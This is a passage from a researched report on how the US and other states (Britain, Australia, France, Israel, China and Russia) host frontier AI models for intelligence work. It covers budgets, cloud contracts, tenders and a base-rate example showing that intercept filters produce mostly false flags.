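Later that month the New York Times reported that the spy agencies were short of the chips they needed for the newest models. Its story, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, cites unnamed current and former US officials. They said the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the agencies. Part of the money was for sites that could support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Congress still had to approve the request. Meanwhile the administration was "reprogramming"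 $800 million, moving money that Congress had already provided for something else.

Because of the shortage, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies on classified clouds could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which required Grace Blackwell chips. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years to build suitable facilities. They ran their classified models primarily on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor its competitors could quickly convert an ordinary data centre for secret work, so the agencies would have faced a long wait even if Congress had provided the money at once.

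The chip shortage left two options, neither very good. Staff could work on some questions over unclassified networks, where the chips were available, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. Staff could also use a model that ran on older hardware. Anthropic's Mythos worked best on the new chips but could run on the previous generation, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain threat. The shortage therefore helps explain why part of the government kept buying from Anthropic while the Pentagon was trying to remove it.

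If one Grace Blackwell rack costs $10 million, including its share of a secure building, power and cooling, then $9 billion would pay for 900 racks, nearly 19 times the 48 in the most demanding case of the earlier example. The $800 million would pay for 80. The $10 million figure is a rough assumption and may be too high. A request of this size makes sense if officials expect very heavy use of AI agents across many agencies.

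The $9 billion request has been reported but not officially confirmed. The White House declined to discuss the shortfall. Its spokesman, Steven Cheung, complained of leaks and "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but gave no other figure. The CIA, the NSA and the companies declined to comment or did not reply. The report is consistent with NSPM-11, issued about two weeks later, which directed agencies to close a "capability gap".

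### AI Arsenal, the government-owned alternative

The Pentagon made a larger request of its own in its 2027 budget documents. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the plan, a $29.5 billion project called the AI Arsenal initiative. The money would pay for data centres on several sites, all accredited as SCIFs and so suitable for intelligence work, and for the chips and AI supercomputers to fill them. Until now, according to the documents, the department has paid for scattered clusters of chips.

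A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that this would be "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure" and would support the rest of the federal government as well as the military. If Congress funded AI Arsenal in full, it would be more than three times the size of the reported chip request, and the government would own much of the hardware it now rents.

The official did not say whether soldiers, civil servants or contractors would operate the centres. Even if the government owned the chips, the Pentagon would presumably still license most of its frontier models from their developers. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* found a smaller sum in the procurement request, $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure". This may be part of the same plan, so adding the two figures could count the same machines twice.

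### What Congress has done with the requests

Congress usually handles such spending in two steps. An authorisation bill sets out what agencies may do and recommends amounts, and an appropriations bill then provides the money. By late November 2026, spending on the spy agencies' chips had made visible progress only at the authorisation step.

The closest public match to the $9 billion request is the 2027 authorisation bill that the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed on 20 July. The committee described the bill as "significantly increasing funding" for access to frontier models, for both intelligence and cyber missions, but gave no figure. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) said in a press release that it had passed its own bill by 14 votes to 3 on 21 May.

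The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the amounts in the Senate bill in a classified annex, which members of the Senate may read. The only large public figure is the total request for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion, which the Director of National Intelligence disclosed on 21 April. If the $9 billion was in that total, it made up about 11 per cent. It may instead have been added later, or been part of the defence budget.

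A sum of $9 billion would be easy to hide in the defence budget. A Congressional Research Service analysis found that the Pentagon's 2025 request included $89.9 billion for classified programmes, more than a tenth of its discretionary total. Some of this is "pass-through" funding, which one organisation requests and another mainly uses. Congress could therefore approve the $9 billion without any public budget line that mentions chips or intelligence.

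On the second step, there is no public sign that Congress has approved the $9 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) announced the last five of its draft bills for 2027 on 16 November. The defence draft, summarised in the committee's *Defense, 2027*, covers the intelligence community as well as the Pentagon and totals nearly $1.1 trillion. But a draft from one chamber is not law, and lawmakers were still looking for a compromise on appropriations in late November. The government is more likely to have already spent some of the $800 million, because that money did not depend on a new appropriation.

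DefenseScoop describes AI Arsenal's funds as mandatory, which here means a one-time sum from a separate budget bill instead of the annual defence bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $350 billion in mandatory funds, including $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", the category where AI data centres would most naturally belong. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money is a poor basis for long-term programmes, and notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous one-time package almost a year after Congress passed it.

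The Senate draft moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory requests into the annual bill. Of that, $40.6 billion is for munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters, which leaves about $13 billion for everything else. So if the whole $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal was in the mandatory request, the Senate committee cannot have moved all of it. The rest would have to wait for the separate bill or come from another source. Congress had also not passed the defence authorisation bill when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed it in September.

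### NSPM-11 and the missing roadmap

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. The new memorandum has four "pillars". Adoption means getting frontier models to national security staff quickly. Adaptation means starting from commercial or open-source products and customising them where necessary. Assurance covers reliability and the government's control over the systems it depends on. Accountability covers civil liberties and the responsibility of commanders and agency heads.

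Most of the memorandum consists of tasks with deadlines of 90 or 120 days. Section 3 orders new policies, including one for governing AI on national security systems. Section 5 covers hiring, training, security practices and test methods. Section 4, on capabilities, matters most for hosting. It orders faster procurement, partnerships to help companies protect their models from theft and copying, closer study of foreign AI, and shared exchanges through which agencies can use one another's data and models across separate secure networks. Such an exchange could let an agency without its own installation benefit from another agency's.

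In section 4(b), the White House told the president's science adviser and the budget director to draw up a computing roadmap within 90 days, together with the heads of the War and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. The roadmap is meant to ensure that every part of the national security enterprise has enough advanced computing. It should include "the commissioning of advanced AI computing facilities" with high security, able to run the next generation of AI at scale, and a test range where agencies can try out AI for national security tasks.

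The order requires only a plan, and the test range in particular depends on money from Congress. "Commissioning" could mean a government building with government chips, a company's data centre on a military base, or a long contract for space in a commercial classified cloud. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as "driving the buildout" of these facilities, which goes further than the text. No facility is known to have resulted from section 4(b).

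The roadmap was due on 3 September 2026, and there was no public sign of it three months later. This is only slight evidence that officials missed the deadline, because section 4(b) does not require them to publish the roadmap, whereas section 5 mentions publication for the security strategy and the test methods. Officials would also have good reason to classify a document listing where the government plans to put its most sensitive computers and how much power they will have. The first public trace of the roadmap may well be a budget request or a construction contract.

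### Companies prepare for more secret work

Companies have not waited for the roadmap. On 30 June 2026 Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*. The credits make it cheaper for an agency to use Amazon's machines, but do not by themselves add Grace Blackwell racks to secure buildings. They also give an agency a reason to stay with its existing supplier, although official policy favours using several. Amazon launched its Secret Cloud for industry on the same occasion. It is for companies with classified work of their own, so it shouldn't be counted as evidence of intelligence use.

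A month later CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading developers, announced a partnership with Leidos, a large defence contractor. They plan to run CoreWeave's platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres for intelligence and defence customers, who could use it to train models as well as run them. Leidos would handle accreditation and security. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) notes that the two companies had not yet signed definitive agreements, and that deployment would depend on the government's needs and budget. It does not name any intelligence agency that has placed an order.

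The Next Web also writes that clearance, not chips, limits classified AI. This seems to contradict the officials who spoke to the New York Times, but both accounts could be true if there are too few accredited buildings with enough power and cooling for the new chips. CoreWeave has plenty of chips and the agencies have secure rooms, but a rack of Grace Blackwells can't process classified data until someone installs it in a secure room.

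The US Army has turned to private developers to deal with the shortage of sites. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle to build a data centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre operator CyrusOne to build one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. According to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026), the developers will use spare Army land under 50-year leases, and each project should involve billions of dollars of private money. The Army gets new computing capacity nearby without paying the full cost of construction.

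Nothing public shows that either of these two projects will hold classified information, let alone a frontier model for intelligence work. Both are on military land, but a fence and armed guards do not make a building a SCIF. It is also unclear whether land leased to a private company for 50 years would count as on-premises under DISA's definition.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission aims to speed up scientific research with AI, though people might mistake it, too, for an intelligence project. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and it uses the supercomputers and data of the national laboratories. Around 15 federal agencies have joined and committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing time and access to models (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official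 emphasizes need for more funding*). A consortium of about 70 organisations supports the work.

Funding also constrains the Genesis mission. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The Senate's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. The department and its laboratories are working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding" and would take a decade.

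In section 4(d) of NSPM-11, the White House told the Energy Secretary to work through the Genesis Mission on AI for national security missions. The Energy Department already has suitable facilities, since Los Alamos has both a classified supercomputer and an OpenAI model. But the order doesn't mention intelligence analysis, and national security work at a weapons laboratory may mean simulating warheads or designing materials. No public evidence shows the Genesis Mission serving an intelligence agency.

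### Do companies run most of it?

Companies run most of the installations described so far, but a list drawn from public announcements will overstate their share of classified hosting for the state. Microsoft and Amazon issue press releases when they win government customers, whereas an agency that bought its own servers and downloaded a model with public weights would have no reason to tell anyone. Agencies could therefore run a good deal of this hosting themselves without it appearing in the public record.

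The reported chip shortage is the best evidence against this worry. The officials who described it were discussing the agencies' own position, not advertising a product, and they said that classified models ran primarily on Amazon's cloud. If the CIA or the NSA had a large hidden centre full of the newest chips, they could probably have used the latest ChatGPT. A smaller government-run system with older chips would be consistent with everything the officials said. The finding is therefore fairly solid for the newest and largest models as of mid-2026, but much weaker for modest ones.

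Los Alamos is an exception because the government owns both the building and the supercomputer, although a contractor runs the laboratory and a company made the model. AI Arsenal, which is still only a request, could change more than anything else on the list because the government would own SCIF-accredited buildings and their chips on a large scale.

The table applies the five questions about ownership to each case. "Probably" marks an inference, and "not stated" means that the answer is not in the public accounts cited above.

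| Case | Building | Chips | Weights | Operator | Logs | Evidence, and link to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 (2024)** | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Developer's, copy in sealed cloud | Microsoft | Not stated | Documented by the company; built for intelligence agencies |
| **Claude through Palantir (2024)** | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic's | Palantir and Amazon | Probably divided by contract | Documented; offered to intelligence agencies |
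| **OpenAI model at Los Alamos (2025)** | Government | Government | OpenAI's | Laboratory contractor | Probably the laboratory | Documented; intelligence use not shown |
| **Claude Gov (2025)** | Probably Amazon | Probably Amazon | Anthropic's | Probably Amazon | Not stated | Use documented by the company, hosting inferred; made for national security agencies |
| **Amazon's $50 billion build-out** | Amazon | Amazon | Various developers' | Amazon | Probably divided by contract | Documented plan; classified share unknown |
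| **Eight-company agreements (2026)** | Probably mostly companies | Probably mostly companies | Various developers' | Not stated | Not stated | Agreements documented; intelligence is a stated purpose |
| **$9 billion chip request** | Probably mostly companies | Not stated | Various developers' | Probably mostly companies | Not stated | Reported; meant for spy agencies |
| **AI Arsenal** | Government | Government | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Request documented; suitable for intelligence, use not shown |
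| **NSPM-11 facilities** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Order for a roadmap documented; no facility known |
| **CoreWeave and Leidos** | Not stated | Probably CoreWeave | Customer's or developer's | CoreWeave and Leidos | Not stated | Plan documented, final agreements unsigned in July; aimed at intelligence agencies |
| **Army leases** | Private, on Army land | Probably private | None named | Probably private | Not stated | Plans announced by the Army; classified and intelligence use not shown |
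| **Genesis Mission** | Government laboratories and partners | Mixed | Various developers' | Laboratory contractors and companies | Not stated | Documented; intelligence use not shown |

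## What is known about other states?

Britain and Australia have copied the American arrangement by renting isolated clouds from Amazon and Google for their secret data. France has an AI supercomputer at a military site and an agreement with a French developer. An Israeli intelligence unit trained a language model on phone calls it had intercepted, and China's army is trying to buy systems built on models that anyone can download. Russia has computers that could run such a model, but the claim that its spies use them this way is based on inference. There is less public evidence for all six countries than for the United States, and most of it concerns contracts and plans.

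### Britain

Britain's intelligence agencies signed a contract in 2021 for Amazon to host their top-secret material. The Financial Times first reported the deal that October. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS wins contract to provide cloud storage to UK spy agencies* (2021), GCHQ, which intercepts communications, championed the deal. The domestic agency MI5 and the foreign agency MI6 were also to use the cloud, as was the Ministry of Defence during joint operations. One planned use was running software that recognises particular voices.

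The contract counts as reported. According to HSToday, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the discussions, and industry experts estimated the price at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years. The data stays in Britain, but in Amazon's own data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics, which noted that no official details were public. *UK Intelligence Agencies and the Commercial Cloud*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, called this a significant break with practice, because people had assumed that the agencies would keep such data on their own systems.

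The deal was made a year before ChatGPT came out, so it can't have been about frontier models, but it gave the agencies a secure place to put one. Amazon already hosts Claude for American agencies in a similar cloud, and it is reasonable to infer that British analysts have some model of this kind by now.

The Ministry of Defence's contract with Google is better documented. Google Cloud (2025) announced in September that it would supply the ministry with an air-gapped version of its cloud, which would keep critical data on British territory under the ministry's "direct control" and let the ministry use Google's AI tools. Government Transformation's *MOD strikes £400m Google Cloud deal to strengthen defence and data security* puts the value at £400 million, gives the main purpose as sharing classified information with the United States, and lists defence intelligence specialists among the users.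 Google sells its Gemini models for this platform, so the ministry can probably run one there, but the contract alone does not prove that it does.

Ministers have also started to spend small sums on reducing their dependence on any one supplier. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies on 2 December 2026. Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026), which an AI system wrote from the government's announcement, gives the details. Arondite gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap one company's model for another without rebuilding the systems around it, which is the problem the Pentagon ran into with Anthropic. Doubleword gets £2 million to give officials 18 months' access to models with public weights on British machines.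 Neither award is described as covering secret material.

### Australia

The Australian government publicly announced on 4 July 2024 that Amazon would build a top-secret cloud for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of GCHQ, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. The Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* says that ten intelligence agencies will use it to share their most sensitive material. Breaking Defense (2024) converts the price to US$1.3 billion, so the chip request that American spy agencies reportedly made in 2026 was about seven times Australia's minimum budget for the decade.

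*Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*, published by the Prime Minister of Australia, calls the country's top-secret cloud "sovereign". iTnews' *Australian government signs AWS to deliver $2bn top-secret cloud* reports that Amazon will build and run it, so "sovereign" refers to the cloud's location and customer.

Australia's plan for a top secret cloud included AI from the start. Silicon Republic's *AWS to provide ‘top secret’ cloud services in Australia* cites a Reuters report that new data centres would let defence agencies use more AI to analyse data, and quotes Rachel Noble, then head of the signals directorate, calling AI "an important game-changer". But in 2024 "AI" could equally have meant image recognition, translation or a chatbot.

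In December 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) also signed a "deed of standing offer" for an air-gapped Google cloud. The deed sets the terms on which the department can place orders over several years, but does not establish how much it has ordered. Both deals are solid evidence of classified hosting, but it is still an inference that Australian analysts use a frontier model on either cloud.

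### France

France has kept more of the equipment under state control. In October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecoms company Orange would install what it called Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer for AI. The ministry wanted to process confidential data without foreign involvement, and to have enough computing power to train and specialise models as well as run them. The machine, called Asgard, is at Mont-Valérien, a fort in the Paris suburb of Suresnes. It opened in September 2025, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025).

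For models, the ministry turned to Mistral AI, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a first cooperation agreement with Mistral in March 2025. A three-year framework deal followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition, and the ministry announced it on 8 January 2026.

The supercomputer and the deal are both documented, but the evidence linking them to intelligence work is weaker. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the ministry's forces, directorates and services may all use Mistral's models and software. France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, belongs to this ministry, so it can probably use them too. But the bodies Reuters gives as examples are a nuclear research commission, an aerospace laboratory and the navy's hydrographers.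 Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics and embedded systems, which suggests use in drones and vehicles more than in intelligence analysis.

It is also an inference, though an easy one, that Mistral's models run on Asgard. If they do, France is the Western ally closest to having the wholly state-run centre described earlier, because it runs a domestic model on a machine at a military site. France probably gives up some capability by using Mistral's models, since they have generally ranked below the best American ones.

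### Israel's Unit 8200

The clearest public case of an intelligence service training its own model on the data it collects is Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the unit was training a large language model on millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians.

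The army had first tried to get a model from a company. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it set up a team to find military uses for the technology. The unit asked OpenAI for direct access to its model and for permission to install it on an internal, offline system. OpenAI refused, though the army later bought access to its models through Microsoft's cloud. The models of the time could also not handle the Arabic dialects that people speak on the phone, though they could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers and official speeches. Few transcripts of dialect speech exist on the internet, but Unit 8200 had an enormous number of recordings.

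So the unit built its own language model. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, it drew on reservists who worked on language models at technology companies. The training data was about 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Even calls with no intelligence value were useful, because they showed the model how people talk. One source gave the example of someone telling a friend to come outside because they were waiting by the school. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, the model also learned Lebanese dialects.

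This evidence is unusually good. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, described the model in a public lecture in Tel Aviv in 2024. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that it existed. Ori Goshen, who co-heads the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, confirmed on the record that some of his employees had worked on it during reserve duty. By comparison, the evidence for the Pentagon's plan for training on classified data comes from one unnamed official.

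The project therefore sits at the top of the "reported" grade, but its use does not, because the model was still in training in the second half of 2024 and the investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed it. The army said only that professionals use its technological tools through a "rigorous process". Unit 8200 was already using smaller language models to transcribe, translate and sort intercepted calls, so crediting the large model with their results would be a mistake.

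It was also a long way from the frontier. At three-quarters of a word per token, 100 billion words make about 130 billion tokens (Arabic may need somewhat more). Meta trained its Llama 3 models, which came out in 2024, on about 15 trillion, more than 100 times as many. A common rule of thumb is that a developer gets the best value from about 20 tokens per parameter, and 130 billion tokens would then suit a model with about 6.5 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

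6 × 6.5 billion × 130 billion ≈ 5 × 10²¹ operations

The largest Llama 3 model took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, several thousand times as many. These figures are rough, because the investigation doesn't give the model's size or say whether it was trained from scratch. If the unit started with somebody else's published weights and trained them further, the model would have inherited much of their general ability. Either way, a small model trained heavily on Palestinian dialect might well have been better than any frontier model of 2024 at interpreting phone calls from Nablus, and much worse at other tasks.

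The risk of memorisation here applies to people who were not suspected of any crime. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was using their highly personal information to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion.

Where the model runs is unclear. Goshen said a security agency needs a system unconnected to other networks. But leaked Microsoft files suggested that a large share of the unit's sensitive data was stored in the company's data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. In September 2025, after press reports about that storage, Microsoft said it had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

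+972 Magazine also mentions that British intelligence agencies are developing language models of their own, but gives no details.

### Hosting without the developer's consent

OpenAI could turn Unit 8200 down because the unit had no other way to get the weights. A developer that publishes its weights cannot stop an agency from getting them. An official, or a contractor with no visible link to the state, can download the file from a public website without opening an account or signing a contract, and staff can then install it. The developer will not learn that the copy exists. The agency can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing requests.

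Meta's terms for Llama banned military use, but Chinese army researchers built a military model on it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use. The head of MI6 said at the Doha Forum in December 2026 that "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*).

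The models a state can download have improved quickly. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and have narrowed the gap with the best Western models. By then, people had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced models. The strongest American models are still available only from their owners, so a state that relies on downloads is some months behind, though that may not matter much for sorting intercepted messages.

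A state that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits each. That is slightly too much for one server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, but two such servers can run it. Export controls on chips therefore do far more to limit how many people can use a downloaded model than to stop a state from running one.

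### China's papers, patents and tenders

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has left an unusually large written record. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) searched army newspapers, research articles, patents and purchasing records for signs that the PLA uses generative AI in intelligence work.

The research articles show both interest and worry. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described using a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build a specialised model for open-source intelligence (intelligence from public material). They wrote that existing language models made up too much to be used directly for such work. Another group from the academy warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems in command and control could have catastrophic consequences.

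The patents are more ambitious. In October 2024, a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, applied to patent a way of fine-tuning ChatGLM, a Chinese model with public weights, on reports from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images and other intelligence. The patent office granted it in May 2025. The proposed system goes further than Unit 8200's project because it would combine nearly every kind of secret source in one model, but an inventor can patent a system without having built it. Army institutes filed other applications for generating news briefs from English-language websites and for processing satellite images. These mention Llama, and the one for news briefs also mentions Qwen.

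Tenders, which are public requests for companies to bid for work, are the closest evidence to actual purchases. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments. DeepSeek hardly appears in these tenders because its breakthrough came in January 2025, a month after the collection ends. By late May 2025, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military purchasing records, though some documents appear more than once and it is unclear from the records whether the purpose was intelligence.

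Later tenders are more specific. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, describes one from August 2025 in which a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images, which together are recognisably intelligence work. In another, an army laboratory wanted sixteen H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, to use with "DeepSeek-70B" and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek-70B is probably the version that DeepSeek made by retraining a Llama model from the American company Meta.

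McFaul and Bresnick also found a tender for a DeepSeek model to work with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. The tender documents a request to put a language model under military control for propaganda, which the American record lacks, but it does not show that the request was fulfilled. Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, provide more evidence about propaganda itself.

### What a tender proves

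A tender proves that an office wanted something and had permission to ask for it, but the office may then cancel the purchase, receive no good bid, or pay for a system that nobody uses. Haver traced one case a little further. In November 2024, a body that was probably part of the army asked for a generative AI system to spot signs of infectious disease online, and a month later it published a ranking of the bidders. Even in that case, nothing shows that the winner delivered a working system.

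Suppliers claim more, but their claims are less reliable. TRS, a Chinese data company, lists "multiple defense departments" and two military universities as customers for its open-source intelligence model, which it built on DeepSeek. Haver accepts that the PLA is likely using the model but notes that sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Another company, DataExa, advertises what it calls China's first military large model. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, published by China: Technosphere, reports that the model comes in several sizes, needs specialised Huawei hardware and is already used by army units. A third firm claimed to have tracked more than 100 American warships within days in early 2026. American officials and former analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they doubted such firms could penetrate stealth communications.

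The tenders are hard to check. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens over six months that named DeepSeek, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies had won most of the contracts, and one of the largest suppliers builds its machines mainly around Huawei chips. According to its story in BusinessWorld, Reuters saw a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, but could not verify all of those Cheung and Lau collected. Probasco and colleagues quote tenders that are no longer online, and they don't cite the originals, so outsiders can't easily repeat their work.

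Public tenders may leave out the most important systems. The PLA publishes them partly to attract companies it has not worked with before, and would presumably buy its most sensitive intelligence tools in secret. The public record could therefore undercount the PLA's systems, even if some of those it lists do not work.

A US State Department spokesperson said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to the Taipei Times (2025). That may be true, but tenders can't establish that the company agreed to the PLA's use of its models, because the PLA could have downloaded the weights like anybody else.

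The contracts, the hardware and the suppliers' accounts make it very likely that parts of the PLA run DeepSeek models on their own premises. The PLA likely also uses them regularly in intelligence work, but this is an inference. There is less reason to suspect that China has a secret model better than its commercial ones. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, companies rather than the government develop China's most capable models. The PLA would also have little need to ask for DeepSeek if it had a better model.

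### Russia

Russia has domestic models and enough computing power to host them. Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank, develops the GigaChat models, and the technology company Yandex develops YandexGPT. In November 2021, seven Russian machines were on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The highest-ranked, Yandex's Chervonenkis, had about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips. That is ample for running a large model, but Meta used roughly ten times as many chips, which were also newer and faster, to train its largest Llama 3 model.

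That list is old, and owners do not have to enter their machines. Western export controls have stopped Russia from buying advanced chips directly since 2022, so it is hard to count what it has added since. President Vladimir Putin told a Moscow conference in November 2025 that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign AI systems, which makes state hosting a stated priority in general terms.

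A Russian intelligence agency could install GigaChat with help from the state-controlled bank that develops it, or download DeepSeek on its own. Russian agencies therefore have the means and motive to host such models on closed networks, but it is only an inference that they do. Pro-Russian propaganda networks' use of AI is not evidence of such hosting, because a network can write its posts with an ordinary commercial service.

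### The six countries compared

The countries differ most in who could interrupt the service. An American company could withhold new models from Britain and Australia, either by its own choice or on orders from the US government. It would have less power over France, and almost none over an army that runs downloaded weights on chips it already owns.

| Country | Hosting | Source of the models | Evidence |
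|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Amazon data centres in Britain for the intelligence agencies; air-gapped Google cloud for the defence ministry | Probably American companies | Amazon contract reported (2021); Google contract documented (2025); use of a frontier model inferred |
| **Australia** | Top-secret cloud that Amazon builds and runs; air-gapped Google cloud on offer to the defence department | Probably American companies | Contracts documented (2024, 2025); use of a frontier model inferred |
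| **France** | Classified supercomputer at a military site | Mistral | Machine and agreement documented (2024 to 2026); intelligence use inferred |
| **Israel** | Not clear for the Unit 8200 model; much other data in Microsoft's cloud in 2025 | Unit 8200's own model; OpenAI's through Microsoft | Training reported (2025); deployment not established |
| **China** | Mostly the army's own premises | DeepSeek, Qwen, ChatGLM and Llama, all with public weights | Requests and patents documented (2023 to 2026); working intelligence systems inferred |
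| **Russia** | Probably domestic machines | Probably GigaChat, YandexGPT or downloaded models | Some computing capacity documented (2021); intelligence hosting inferred |

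## What do intelligence agencies use the models for, and how well do they work?

Intelligence agencies use language models mainly to process material that their staff would never have time to read. American officials have confirmed using AI to translate, search, summarise and draft. The military has also used its Maven system, which includes a language model, to help strike thousands of targets in Iran. The agencies have published almost nothing about how often the models are wrong. In public tests, the best models were not far behind the best human forecasters by late 2025, but some of the strongest models of 2026 still guess at least half the time when they lack the fact needed to answer.

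### From a phone call to a report

Suppose an agency intercepts a call in which a crane driver tells his brother that he has to work on Thursday night because a ship is coming in. The ship is carrying missiles, but neither man says so. Before the call is any use to a minister, the agency has to record it, translate it, pick it out from millions of others, compare it with other evidence and write up the result.

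Language models mostly help agencies interpret information and do little to collect it. *ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as work in which decision-makers delegate both their senses and their "sense-making". The main exception is hacking, because a model that finds software flaws could open up new sources. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cites a New York Times report from August 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, partly to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This doesn't show that the NSA has stolen anything with it.

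Translation is a much older use. Linda Weissgold, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate until 2023, told Fortune (2024) that the agency already used ordinary AI for translation and for alerting analysts outside office hours. Because the events were classified, the alerts told analysts only to come in and look at something. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes an NSA programme that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages automatically. Such software existed before ChatGPT, so the programme is not evidence that the NSA uses a frontier model for this work.

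Language models could help most with sorting intercepts. A keyword search for "missile" would miss the crane driver's call, but an analyst could tell a model which port and which night matter and ask for any call that fits. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, AI has proved particularly valuable to American agencies for finding overlooked intercepts. But Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) quotes the NSA's head of cybersecurity, David Imbordino, as saying in September 2026 that the agency was still "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". Most likely, AI already sorts some intercepts and the NSA wants it to sort far more.

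### A hundred messages in ten million

Almost none of the messages a signals agency collects are relevant, which limits how useful even an excellent filter can be. For example, a filter might catch 99 per cent of relevant messages and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the rest. If the agency ran it on 10 million messages, of which 100 were relevant, it would flag about 99 relevant messages and 100,000 irrelevant ones.

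| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| **Irrelevant** | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| **Total** | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If an analyst needs two minutes to check each flag, finding the 99 correct ones takes more than 3,300 hours, or about 420 eight-hour shifts.

The filter still saves a lot of time for analysts who read flagged messages before acting on them, because reading all 10 million messages would take 100 times as long as reading only the flagged ones. But an official who puts people on a watch list just because the filter flagged their calls will be wrong about 999 times in 1,000.

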